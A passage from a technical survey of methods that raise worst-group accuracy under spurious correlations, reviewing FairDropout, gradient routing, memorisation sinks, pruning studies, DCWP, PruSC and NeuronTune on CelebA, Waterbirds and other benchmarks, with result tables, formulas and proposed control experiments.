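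The CelebA demonstration uses a ResNet-50 with FairDropout after the third block and both fractions set to 0.2. That block has 1,024 output channels, of which about 205 are shared and 819 are reserved. Each photograph is assigned about 164 of the reserved channels, so each reserved channel is active for a fifth of the training set, or about 32,600 photographs, including about 277 of blond men. No reserved channel belongs to a single photograph, unlike neurons 9 and 10, which belonged to image C. Each photograph instead has its own combination of channels, and a channel that is active for 32,600 faces can easily learn something general about hair.

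Tuning needs no group labels, because Nanfack and Belilovsky choose the settings by worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any class, on the validation set. Yang and colleagues tested this rule for choosing when to stop training. On average over six datasets, worst-group accuracy on the test set was 1.8 points below the best reached during training when they stopped by worst-class accuracy, and 15.0 points below when they stopped by overall accuracy.

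On CelebA the drop was larger, at 5.0 points, and it varied a lot between methods. Only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in the validation set are men, so accuracy on the blond class mostly measures how well the network classifies blond women.

### The same network with the reserved neurons on and off

In the CelebA demonstration, worst-group test accuracy settled at about 45% with the reserved neurons on, close to the accuracy of ordinary ERM in the same study, and at about 80% with them off. If the worst group is blond men in both cases, the network correctly classifies about 63 more of the 180 blond men in the test set when the neurons are off.

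The weights are the same in both cases, so differences in training length or learning rate can't explain the gap. The reserved neurons harm predictions for the worst group when they are on. But a new photograph has no assigned neurons, and the "on" condition presumably switches on all 819 reserved channels. In training, the network never had more than about 164 of them on, so some of the damage could come from running it in a state it had never trained in. Switching on a random 164 reserved channels for each test photograph would show whether it does.

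Another possibility is that dropping the neurons makes the network predict "blond" more often. Only 15% of the training images show blond people, so a network trained with ERM tends to predict "not blond". A shift the other way would raise accuracy for blond men but lower it for people with dark hair, whose accuracy could fall as far as 80% without bringing WGA below the reported 80%. Accuracy for all four groups, before and after dropping the neurons, would show the size of any such drop.

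### Results on five datasets

Nanfack and Belilovsky ran FairDropout in the benchmark library of Yang and colleagues and took the scores for the other methods from the published benchmark. They seem to have swapped ERM's scores on CelebA and Waterbirds, which are 57.6% and 69.1% in the benchmark but 69.1% and 57.6% in their table. The scores of every other method on these two datasets match the benchmark.

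Correcting the misplaced ERM scores raises FairDropout's gain on CelebA from 6.5 to 18.0 points and lowers its gain on Waterbirds from 20.2 to 8.7. The table below uses the corrected figures and gives WGA in per cent, averaged over three runs, for methods that use no group labels in training or validation.

| Dataset | ERM | FairDropout | DFR | FairDropout, then DFR | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
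| CelebA | 57.6 | 75.6 | 73.7 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| MetaShift | 82.1 | 85.9 | 81.4 | 87.7 | 85.1 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 77.8 | 89.0 | 89.9 | 77.5 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 70.3 | 63.8 | 71.8 | 66.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6 | 70.6 | 67.1 | 70.3 | 68.7 |

FairDropout beats ERM on every dataset. On CelebA, it leads the next-best method, class-balanced resampling, by only 1.5 points, and both scores have standard deviations above two points. Its lead on MetaShift is similarly small. On MultiNLI, FairDropout beats ERM by 3.9 points, but with three runs each and standard deviations of 2.4 and 2.3, the difference is only about twice its standard error.

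The gain on MIMIC-CXR is small but steady. Yang and colleagues found that existing methods brought little improvement on datasets with attribute imbalance, such as MIMIC-CXR and MultiNLI, so gains on these datasets are interesting. But a method that reduced overfitting in general could also produce them.

DFR, which retrains only the last layer, scores 11 points higher than FairDropout on Waterbirds. Nanfack and Belilovsky suggest that features pretrained on ImageNet transfer especially well to this dataset. The validation set probably matters too. Without group labels, this version of DFR balances only the classes, but the Waterbirds validation set already splits each class evenly between land and water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. On CelebA, whose validation set has few blond men, DFR reaches only 73.7%, compared with the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained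 with group labels.

Applying DFR after FairDropout gives the highest score on every dataset except MIMIC-CXR, where FairDropout alone scores 0.3 points higher. On Waterbirds the combination beats DFR alone by 0.9 points, so retraining the last layer could account for almost all of the gain over ERM there. The combination beats DFR alone by 3.9 points on CelebA and by 8.0 on MultiNLI, where 2.6 of those points reflect DFR alone doing worse than ERM.

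The amount of tuning may have differed. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings for each algorithm. Nanfack and Belilovsky list ranges that allow 960 combinations for a ResNet-50, but do not state how many they tried.

That matters because FairDropout is sensitive to p_gen. The next table gives WGA with p_mem at 0.1.

| p_gen | CelebA | MIMIC-CXR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
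| 0.4 | 59.5 | 65.4 |
| 0.2 | 71.7 | 66.2 |

On CelebA, reducing the proportion of shared neurons from 0.5 to 0.2 raises worst-group accuracy by more than 15 points. At 0.5, the method does slightly worse than ERM. All three MIMIC-CXR scores are below ERM's 68.6%, so the 70.6% in the benchmark must come from a different combination of settings.

### The missing controls

Worst-group accuracy rises as the shared part of the layer shrinks. This may be because a small shared part has little room for memorised detail, but the result fits equally well with the simpler explanation that any narrow layer at that point in the network would have the same effect. Nanfack and Belilovsky do not report results for a narrower layer or for ordinary dropout.

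The narrow-layer control would train a network with the 205 shared channels and none reserved for memorising exceptions. At test time, it would be the same size as FairDropout's network. If its worst-group accuracy were also near 80%, the reserved channels would be unnecessary. If it stayed near 45%, the reserved channels would look like the cause of FairDropout's higher accuracy.

Ordinary dropout at the same position and a similar rate would test whether noise in the layer is enough to raise WGA. A closer comparison would keep the 205 shared channels, choose each photograph's 164 reserved channels afresh at every epoch, and still drop all the reserved channels at test time. This would remove only the fixed link between a photograph and its channels. If WGA rose just as much, FairDropout would be working for some reason other than that link.

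Nanfack and Belilovsky acknowledge that FairDropout assumes the shared neurons memorise less, and they leave this assumption for later work. The tracing tools from the earlier sections could test it. If the assumption holds, the greedy search for the fewest neurons whose removal flips a prediction should mostly find reserved neurons when it is run on examples of blond men after FairDropout training. It should also have to remove more neurons when only the shared ones are on.

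### Reserved neurons in language models

Reserving neurons works in larger language models if the aim is to remove something from them. The four studies described here measured loss (which is lower the better a model predicts the next word) or quantities derived from it, and none measured WGA. Among the studies in this section, only FairDropout reports WGA for reserved neurons in a language model, on MultiNLI.

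In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) let the researcher decide which neurons each piece of training data may update. All neurons take part in the prediction, but a mask blocks the gradient from reaching some of them. In one experiment, they added extra neurons to a model with 28 million parameters and steered what it learned from children's stories about forests and trees towards those neurons. Deleting the neurons after training raised the loss on such stories. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed more of what the model had learned from forest stories than leaving the labelled ones out of training did, but the loss on other stories was also higher.

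Cloud and colleagues attribute the result to what they call absorption. Once the reserved neurons have learned about forests from the labelled stories, they also help with the unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network is under less pressure to learn about forests. This is useful for deleting knowledge, but it could be a drawback on Waterbirds. If the reserved neurons learned to recognise a duck's bill, the shared neurons would be under less pressure to learn it, and the network would lose that ability when the reserved neurons were dropped at test time.

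Deleting reserved neurons can also damage a model's performance on unrelated text. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related words to a small set of neurons. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 rise on virology text. A short round of training on ordinary text repaired most of the damage. After further training on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

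*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) studied this side effect in a model trained 128 times on each of 100 children's stories and once on each of 20,000 others. The repeated stories updated only the reserved neurons, and the other stories updated only the shared ones. Even with all its neurons on, the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model, because the shared neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the reserved neurons made its predictions worse still, and the harm grew as training went on. The reserved neurons had contributed to predictions throughout training, and the shared neurons had adapted to their presence.

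MemSinks is close to example-tied dropout. A story's identity number determines which reserved neurons are on, and the shared neurons learn from every story. Since each reserved neuron is off for most stories, the shared neurons can't come to depend on it. With the reserved neurons removed, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method at least halved the gap between the loss on repeated text and the loss on new text.

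Ghosal and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the reshuffling control that FairDropout lacks. They sometimes gave repeated stories a random identity number, so that the same story switched on different neurons. The method tolerated this in up to 10% of cases, but at 50% it isolated memorised text much less well. Isolating repeated text therefore depends on the link between an example and its neurons.

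The language-model results give no direct reason to expect FairDropout to raise worst-group accuracy. MemSinks closes the gap mostly by making the model worse on text it has memorised, while its predictions on new text stay about as good as before. That counts as success for privacy or copyright, but FairDropout has to improve predictions on new minority examples.

A later version of gradient routing, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), deals with the shared neurons' dependence on the reserved ones by zeroing the reserved neurons whenever the model trains on text about topics it should retain. The model therefore learns to work without them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues used this method to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At equal loss on other topics, the model's loss on biology was higher than when they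 filtered biology articles out of the training data. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small removable module for each sensitive subject and sometimes switch on a random module during general training. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, a model with a module removed performed nearly like one never trained on that subject. They measured performance as the share of ordinary training that would give the same loss. In a small test on children's stories, this share was 0.95 for the topics they kept, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data.

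Both of these methods need labels for at least some of the material to be removed. On Waterbirds, someone would have to label the minority images or the backgrounds. FairDropout needs no such labels because it treats every image alike, but this also leaves it with no way to direct the background, which most of the images share, to the neurons it will switch off.

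## Ordinary pruning and masks trained to remove spurious features

Engineers usually prune networks to make them smaller and faster, not to remove spurious features. They can often remove most of the weights with little loss of average accuracy, but the loss tends to fall on rare or difficult examples, so ordinary pruning is more likely to lower worst-group accuracy (WGA) than to raise it. To raise WGA, a method needs another rule for choosing what to remove. A line of work that began in 2020 learns this rule by training the mask.

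### Which examples lose accuracy under compression

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied magnitude pruning, which zeroes the weights closest to zero at intervals during training. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared them with unpruned ones. On ImageNet, removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%. In 637 of the 1,000 classes, the change in accuracy differed significantly from the average change. At 30% pruning, 68 classes differed significantly, compared with about 50 expected by chance at the 5% significance level.

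They also looked for test images that most pruned networks labelled differently from most unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, about a tenth of the ImageNet test images fell into this group. In a study with 85 participants, 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, and 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others. Pruning therefore changes predictions both on badly labelled images and on valid but unusual ones.

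The follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020), studies blond-hair classification in CelebA. Removing 95% of a ResNet-18's weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The paper reports error rates by gender, which readers can use to calculate each group's accuracy.

| CelebA group | Unpruned (%) | 95% pruned (%) | Change in points | Share of correct answers lost |
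| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blond man | 37.4 | 32.1 | −5.3 | 14% |
| Blond woman | 80.9 | 73.2 | −7.7 | 10% |
| Non-blond woman | 95.9 | 95.6 | −0.3 | 0.3% |
| Non-blond man | 99.1 | 98.6 | −0.5 | 0.5% |

Hooker and colleagues instead emphasise that the false positive rate rose by 49.5% for men and by 6.3% for women, which they link to the scarcity of blond men in the training data. But the false positives among men are dark-haired men misclassified as blond, so the 49.5% figure describes one of the largest groups, and the rate rose only from 0.93% to 1.39%. Better evidence of harm to the rarest group is that WGA fell by five points while average accuracy fell by little more than one. Blond women lost even more points than blond men, although they make up 14% of the training set, so pruning seems to harm the whole of the rarer class as well as the rarest group.

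### Why removing small weights can harm rare groups

Suppose a network decides between waterbird and landbird by adding up weighted features. The background has a weight of 1 and counts as +1 for water and −1 for forest. Ten details of the bill have a weight of 0.15 each, and each counts as +1 for a duck and −1 for a sparrow. A duck in a forest scores −1 + 10 × 0.15 = 0.5, which is positive, so the network correctly classifies it as a waterbird.

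Magnitude pruning removes the ten small weights before the large one. The duck in the forest then scores −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird. Ducks on lakes and sparrows in forests are still classified correctly, so average accuracy stays high while WGA drops to zero. Because magnitude pruning depends only on the size of the weights, it would also remove the ten small weights if they instead detected an odd branch in one training photograph, which would erase a memorised detail without harming accuracy on new images.

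Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, give a more general analysis. They measure the harm to group a by the rise in its average loss J:

R(a) = J(θ̄; D_a) − J(θ; D_a)

Here θ is the original weights, θ̄ is the pruned weights and D_a is the group's data. A Taylor expansion gives an upper limit on the harm:

R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ · ‖θ̄ − θ‖ + ½ λ(H_a) · ‖θ̄ − θ‖² + higher-order terms

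The distance ‖θ̄ − θ‖ is the same for every group, so any difference between groups must come from the other factors. The gradient g_a measures how strongly the group's loss responds to a small change in the weights. The largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix, λ(H_a), measures how sharply the loss curves.

Both factors tend to be larger for small groups. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of all training examples add up to zero. With two groups of 900 and 100 examples, the groups' total gradients must cancel, so the average gradient of the small group is nine times as long as that of the large one. The curvature depends partly on f(1 − f), where f is the predicted probability, which is 0.25 for an image on the decision boundary and about 0.01 for one that the network classifies with 99% confidence.

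Tran and colleagues found the expected pattern in UTKFace, a set of face photographs they classified by ethnicity. As they pruned more of a ResNet-18, accuracy held steady or rose for the largest group (42% of the images) and fell sharply for the smallest (7%). They also propose penalising differences between groups in gradient length and distance to the decision boundary during training, and report that this largely removes the disparity.

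The analysis applies better to networks that have failed to learn their rare examples than to networks that have memorised them. If a network assigns 99.9% probability to the right label of every rare example, the gradient and curvature for that group are close to zero, so the formula gives little reason to expect pruning to harm it more than other groups. The curvature factor also supports the view that narrow margins, rather than memorisation, explain You and colleagues' tracing results.

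The unequal effects also depend on how the model is trained. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), another study of CelebA, used fairly long training because this raised accuracy and lowered the measured bias.

The most recent work extends the question to language and speech models. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) measured how strongly compressed language models prefer stereotyped statements. Under one pruning method, the preference rose by about 7 points for men and fell by about 9 for women, so the overall score barely changed. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), on speech models, still describes the effect of compression on bias as an open question, with results that vary by method, domain and demographic group.

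### Training a mask for a purpose

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, wanted to know which weights a trained network uses for a given task. Their method leaves the weights alone and learns only which ones to keep:

1. Choose a task and collect examples of it.
2. Freeze every weight w_i and give it a number l_i, called a logit. The probability of keeping the weight is σ(l_i) = 1/(1 + exp(−l_i)). All weights start with a probability of 0.9, which is a logit of about 2.2.
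3. For each batch of examples, draw a random mask from these probabilities and multiply each weight by its entry.
4. Adjust the logits to lower the loss.
5. At the end, keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

The loss combines the usual label loss, cross-entropy, with a sparsity penalty:

L = L_CE + α Σ l_i

The penalty lowers every logit at the same rate, so a weight survives only if the label loss pushes its logit back up. The constant α sets how useful a weight must be to survive.

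Step 3 uses a method called Gumbel-sigmoid sampling. It draws two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

s_i = σ((l_i − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

b_i = [1(s_i > 0.5) − s_i]_stop + s_i

where the temperature τ controls how close s_i tends to be to 0 or 1, and 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a logit of 2.2, drawing 0.5 and 0.5 subtracts nothing, and the weight stays. Drawing 0.01 and 0.9 subtracts about 3.8, which makes the total negative and removes the weight. Over many draws, the weight stays 90% of the time.

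In the formula for b_i, the two copies of s_i cancel, so the mask entry is exactly 0 or 1. A hard switch gives no useful gradient, so the gradient calculation treats the bracket marked "stop" as a constant and uses the slope of the remaining s_i. Csordás and colleagues require hard switches because a mask with intermediate values could rescale the weights and make the network compute something new.

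The masks cover individual weights rather than whole neurons, because two functions can share a neuron while using different weights. In one experiment, the researchers trained masks for an image classifier with one class left out of the data. The masks removed the weights that only that class had needed, and accuracy on the class fell sharply. The classifier often mislabelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

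### Modular risk minimisation

If a mask can isolate the weights for one class, it might also isolate the weights for the right feature. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, using handwritten digits whose colours usually predicted the label. A network trained by ERM relied on colour. They then froze its weights and trained a mask on digits whose colours carried no information about the label, and the resulting subnetwork recognised the digits by shape.

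This shows that one can build a shape classifier from weights in the biased network. It doesn't show that training had already built one, because choosing which of so many weights to keep is itself a form of learning, and the mask was trained on unbiased data. In their slides, Zhang and colleagues call this version an oracle because it uses information about the test data that a practitioner would not have.

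Zhang and colleagues' practical method, modular risk minimisation, trains the full network, learns a sparse mask, and then resets the surviving weights to their starting values and retrains them. It adapts the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network contains a small subnetwork that can do about as well when trained alone. They report that the method works on several tasks and combines with other techniques for handling changes in the data.

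A later test with biased training data was less encouraging. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, reimplemented modular risk minimisation and compared it with ERM on coloured digits. When 0.5% of the training images broke the link between colour and digit, modular risk minimisation reached 61.0% accuracy on a balanced test set, against 62.4% for ERM. When 5% of the images broke the link, both reached 95.2%. On two other datasets, modular risk minimisation scored between 1.1 points below ERM and 2.5 points above it.

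Park and colleagues explain the failure with a linear classifier. It has one reliable feature, which always matches the label, and D spurious features, each of which matches with probability p. Let π_inv be the probability of keeping the reliable weight, π_i that of keeping spurious weight i, and α_i the size of that spurious weight relative to the reliable one. They prove that

training error ≤ 2 exp(−2 (π_inv + (2p − 1) Σ α_i π_i)² / (4 Σ α_i² + 1))

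On test data where the spurious features carry no information, p is 0.5, so 2p − 1 is zero and the sum over π_i disappears. Keeping spurious weights therefore lowers the upper limit on training error but not on test error. At p = 0.95, the factor 2p − 1 is 0.9, so training a mask on such data favours keeping a spurious weight almost as much as a reliable one of the same size. A gap between these upper limits doesn't prove an equal gap between the errors, but the argument does lead to a remedy, which is to give the exceptions more weight and so bring the effective p closer to 0.5.

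### DCWP: weighting the exceptions

Debiased contrastive weight pruning (DCWP), the method that Park and colleagues built on this argument, needs no labels for the spurious attribute in training:

1. Train a helper network with a loss that emphasises examples it already finds easy, which makes it depend heavily on shortcuts. Treat the training examples it gets wrong as the exceptions.
2. Train the main network by ERM and freeze it.
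3. Train a mask, drawing each exception up to 80 times as often as other examples.
4. Fine-tune the surviving weights, again with extra weight on the exceptions.

If 1% of the examples are exceptions, drawing each one 80 times as often as an ordinary example makes them about 45% of the draws. Steps 3 and 4 also use a contrastive loss, which makes the features of exceptions more similar to those of ordinary examples in the same class. In Waterbirds, for example, it makes the features of a duck in a forest more similar to those of ducks on lakes.

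An ablation on coloured digits, with 1% exceptions, separates the parts. The last column gives accuracy on a balanced test set.

| Mask | Extra weight on exceptions | Contrastive loss | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | No | 43.1 |
| Yes | Only while training the mask | No | 50.3 |
| No | Yes | No | 73.2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 79.3 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 84.8 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 88.0 |

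Giving the exceptions extra weight raised accuracy by 30 points without any pruning. Adding the mask to the full set of losses raised it by another 8.7 points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 47.0% for ERM, 67.9% for DCWP without the mask and 79.3% for DCWP with it.

The mask therefore seems to help, but these comparisons don't show that it has to remove spurious weights. A random mask of the same size, followed by the same fine-tuning, might also limit overfitting. Park and colleagues tested a standard pruning algorithm on small photographs with artificial corruptions. It scored 44.2%, compared with 45.7% for the full network and 60.2% for DCWP. Pruning alone is evidently not enough, but DCWP also gave extra weight to the exceptions, which the standard algorithm did not.

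They also argue that drawing a new random mask at every step keeps the network from memorising the few exceptions. This is plausible while the weights are frozen, but they don't measure memorisation. The final fine-tuning changes the weights under a fixed mask and shows the network the same exceptions many times, so it could memorise them then.

### PruSC: separating clusters

DCWP, like JTT, depends on a network that still misclassifies the exceptions, but few mistakes remain once ERM has fitted 99% of the training set. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) avoids this problem with PruSC, a method that uses the positions of images in the trained network's feature space.

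They found that images with the same spurious attribute lie close together. When they sorted CelebA features into eight clusters, assigning each cluster its most common gender gave the right gender for 97.3% of the images, although the network had never seen gender labels. PruSC uses such clusters as follows:

1. Cluster the training images by their features in the last hidden layer.
2. Build a smaller training set, usually a tenth of the original, with equal numbers from each class. Include every image that lies in a cluster where at least 90% of the images belong to another class. Draw the rest evenly from the other clusters.
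3. Freeze the network and train a mask on this set, removing about half the weights.
4. Fine-tune the remaining weights on the same set for two to five epochs, using only the label loss.

Step 2 rebalances the data without group labels. A blond man in a cluster of dark-haired men is likely to be an exception, so he always enters the smaller set. Step 3 adds a contrastive term to the mask loss, L = L_CE + α Σ l_i + β L_con. For an image with features z, the term is

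L_con = −Σ_i log [ exp(z·z_i⁺/τ) / (Σ_p exp(z·z_p⁺/τ) + Σ_n exp(z·z_n⁻/τ)) ]

The z⁺ are features of images from the same class but other clusters, and the z⁻ are features of images from the same cluster. For a sparrow in a forest cluster, the loss favours masks that move its features closer to those of sparrows in other clusters and away from those of everything in its own cluster, including other sparrows. A mask can do this by removing weights that detect forest. If a cluster had formed around a useful feature, such as bill shape, the loss would instead favour removing the weights that detect that feature.

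The table gives WGA over five runs with a ResNet-50. "DFR, same subset" retrains only the last layer on the set from step 2.

| Method | Group labels | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | No | 49.7 | 34.4 | 74.9 |
| DCWP | No | 73.2 | 45.1 | 66.4 |
| DFR, same subset | No | 67.7 | 48.8 | 75.5 |
| PruSC | No | 89.7 | 75.1 | 82.5 |
| DFR | Yes | 88.3 | 77.7 | 91.5 |

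PruSC outperforms the other methods without group labels on all three datasets. The ISIC training data contain no malignant lesions beside a coloured patch, so Le and colleagues made test images of this kind by pasting patches in. DFR's training included such images, while PruSC's did not. On Waterbirds, DFR with group labels scores nine points higher than PruSC, partly because it can use a balanced validation set. DCWP scores below ERM there, perhaps because it is hard to find enough misclassified images when the network fits its training set so well.

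The 89.7% on CelebA is not directly comparable with CelebA scores from other papers, because the training set appears to differ from the standard one. An appendix lists 74,560 training images instead of the usual 162,770, and only 1,558 of them show non-blond women, compared with 71,629 in the standard set. The rule "women are blond, men are not" is right for 96.4% of these images, against 55.1% in the standard set, so the task is probably closer to Waterbirds than to ordinary CelebA. The main text gives other proportions, but the results fit the appendix, since ERM with a ResNet-18 scored 78.5% on non-blond women and 98.9% on blond women.

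### How much of the gain comes from the mask

Le and colleagues took PruSC apart on CelebA with a ResNet-18, for which ERM had a WGA of 50.2%.

| Mask | Fine-tuning | WGA (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary: label loss and sparsity penalty only | Yes | 41.8 | 91.5 |
| Contrastive | None | 43.7 | 89.6 |
| None | Whole network, on the rebalanced subset | 78.9 | 87.9 |
| None | Last layer only, on the rebalanced subset | 79.5 | 83.8 |
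| Contrastive | On the rebalanced subset (PruSC) | 89.6 | 90.1 |

In three comparisons from PruSC and DCWP, roughly two thirds to four fifths of the improvement needs no pruning. Fine-tuning on the rebalanced subset without a mask raises WGA by 28.7 points, 73% of PruSC's total gain of 39.4, and the contrastive mask adds the remaining 10.7. In the DCWP ablation, reweighting and the contrastive loss without the mask achieved 65% of the gain on CelebA and 81% on coloured digits.

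Each part's share of the gain depends on the order in which the parts are added. Applying the contrastive mask first lowers worst-group accuracy by 6.5 points, and fine-tuning then raises it by 45.9. The mask helps only after the remaining weights have adjusted to the loss of the others. Its benefit therefore comes from its interaction with rebalancing, and it would be too strong to claim that pruning by itself accounts for a quarter of the gain.

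The ordinary mask is harder to interpret because Le and colleagues do not clearly state which data they used to fine-tune it. If they used the rebalanced subset, an ordinary mask destroys most of the benefit of fine-tuning, and the contrastive loss is essential for choosing the weights. If they used the full training set, the gap between 41.8% and 89.6% reflects both a better mask and better data. A random mask that removes half the weights, followed by fine-tuning on the rebalanced subset, would be a useful comparison here too.

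Rebalancing may matter less on the other datasets. Retraining the last layer on the same subset raised WGA by 14.4 points on ISIC, compared with 40.7 for PruSC, and by 0.6 points on Waterbirds, compared with 7.6 for PruSC. But PruSC also fine-tunes the earlier layers, and the ablation without a mask covers only CelebA.

One result conflicts with the idea that the mask works by removing gender. When Le and colleagues replaced the clusters with the true gender labels and balanced the groups exactly, WGA was 84.8%, almost five points lower than with automatically found clusters. The clusters may also capture other attributes, such as beards and age, or they may suit the contrastive loss better because they follow the network's own features. The timing of the contrastive loss also matters, since keeping it during fine-tuning lowered WGA from 89.6% to 67.7%.

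The mask can also lower accuracy for groups that ERM classified well. PruSC raised accuracy from 50.2% to 91.2% for blond men and from 78.5% to 90.5% for non-blond women, but lowered it from 98.9% to 89.6% for blond women. When Le and colleagues divided the images by age instead of gender, accuracy for older people without blond hair fell from 90.9% to 81.4%, which made them the worst group. PruSC doesn't need to know the spurious attribute, but it can still reduce accuracy for a group that nobody is monitoring.

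DCWP and PruSC both learn their masks after ERM training and aim to remove spurious features, not memorised examples. The fine-tuning method of You and colleagues instead prunes 0.01% of the neurons in a temporary copy of the network, because those neurons supposedly memorise examples. PruSC may miss some memorised exceptions. It selects images whose features lie among those of another class, so it would miss a blond man if the network had memorised him so thoroughly that his features lay among those of blond women. A mask could still remove memorised details by accident, since it deletes half the weights. If it does, accuracy on blond men in the training set should fall towards its level on the test set when the mask is applied, before any fine-tuning.

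## Penalising or muting neurons tied to a spurious feature

Papers on spurious correlations often don't distinguish neurons that store exceptions from neurons that encode the spurious feature itself. A neuron that detects an odd branch beside one training duck stores an exception, while one that detects water or trees encodes the background and responds to thousands of images. You et al. and Nanfack and Belilovsky target the neurons that store exceptions. The methods below, like PruSC's masks, target the spurious feature, here the background.

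Removing background neurons should raise or preserve minority accuracy in both training and testing, while removing neurons that store exceptions should lower it in training. Suppose a network adds 1 × background to 0.6 × bill, and positive totals mean "waterbird". A duck in a forest scores −1 for the background and +0.6 for the bill, a total of −0.4, so the network classifies it as a landbird. Muting the background leaves 0.6, which corrects the answer for any duck in any forest.

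### NeuronTune: muting feature dimensions after training

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, look for background neurons by comparing a network's mistakes with its correct answers. They call the neurons of the last hidden layer dimensions. The method works on a network that ERM has already trained:

1. Freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Run the validation images through the network and, within each class, separate the misclassified images from the correctly classified ones.
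3. Give each dimension i a spuriousness score for each class y: δ(i, y) = median activation on misclassified images − median activation on correctly classified images.
4. Set to zero every dimension that scores above zero for at least one class.
5. Retrain the last layer on training images, with equal numbers from each class and the chosen dimensions held at zero.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, and keep the version with the largest sum of absolute scores.

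On Waterbirds, most misclassified landbirds have water behind them. A dimension that detects water might have a median activation of 0.8 on misclassified landbirds and 0.1 on correctly classified ones, so its score is 0.7 and it is muted. A dimension that detects a sparrow's bill might have medians of 0.3 and 0.6, so its score for landbirds is −0.3.

No step uses group labels, not even the choice of version in step 6. The table gives WGA over five runs. Zheng and colleagues took the scores for ERM and DFR from earlier work, and DFR used group labels. CivilComments is a set of online comments that a model must label as toxic or not. The spurious attribute is the mention of demographic groups.

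| Method | Images for scoring | Images for retraining | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | – | – | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Retraining without muting | – | Training | 82.7 | 53.9 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| NeuronTune | Training | Training | 78.0 | 58.5 | 42.0 | 80.0 |
| NeuronTune | Validation | Training | 92.2 | 83.1 | 72.1 | 82.4 |
| NeuronTune | Half of validation | Other half | 92.5 | 87.3 | 72.5 | 82.7 |
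| DFR | – | Half of validation | 92.4 | 87.0 | 70.8 | 81.8 |

NeuronTune matches or beats DFR on all four datasets when both retrain on validation data. The benefit of muting varies widely between datasets. When retraining uses the training set, muting adds 29 points on CelebA and about nine on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but less than one on CivilComments, where class-balanced retraining produces almost all of the gain.

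Scoring the dimensions on training examples works badly, and on Waterbirds and MultiNLI it is worse than not muting at all. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the network has already memorised patterns in those examples. As with JTT, a network that has memorised the exceptions makes few mistakes for the method to use. Memorisation therefore makes the neurons that encode the background hard to find, which is a practical reason to distinguish the two targets. The balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set also help, but they can't fully explain why scoring on validation data works better, because muting helps most on CelebA, whose validation set is not balanced.

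On CelebA, multiplying the chosen dimensions by 0.2 instead of zero gave a WGA of 71.5%, compared with 73.0% for no muting and 87.3% for full muting. Partial muting fails because the retrained last layer can undo the reduction by making its weights on those dimensions five times larger.

It is less clear that the rule picks out spurious dimensions specifically. Non-blond people whom the network mistakes for blond probably have lighter hair than most, so a useful detector of light hair could score above zero for the non-blond class and be suppressed. Zheng and colleagues argue that a dimension flagged for one class can't be a core feature of another in a well-defined task, but light hair seems to be a counterexample. Still, in their pictures, the images that most activated the highest-scoring dimensions for non-blond people all showed women, which offers some support for the rule.

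A dimension unrelated to the errors would also score above zero for a given class about half the time by chance, so with two classes the rule could mute around three quarters of such dimensions. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many dimensions they muted, or what happens when the same number are muted at random.

The theory behind NeuronTune also does not explain the size of the gains. It uses a linear model in which the spurious feature matches the label with probability p. When p = 0.95 and the spurious feature has little noise, ERM gives the spurious feature a weight of about 0.9 and the core feature about 0.1. The proof shows that NeuronTune leaves the spurious weight at 0.9 and raises the core weight to about 0.9. On an exception, the two features point in opposite directions and cancel, so the model should get about half the exceptions right, which is better than ERM but far below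 92%. The proof also assumes that every neuron responds about equally to both features, which is hard to reconcile with ERM weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

### Penalties on the feature layer during training

A penalty on the features can act while the network is still learning them. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Representation*, add two terms to the training loss L:

minimise L + λ₁ ‖Φ‖_* + λ₂ ‖Φ‖_F²

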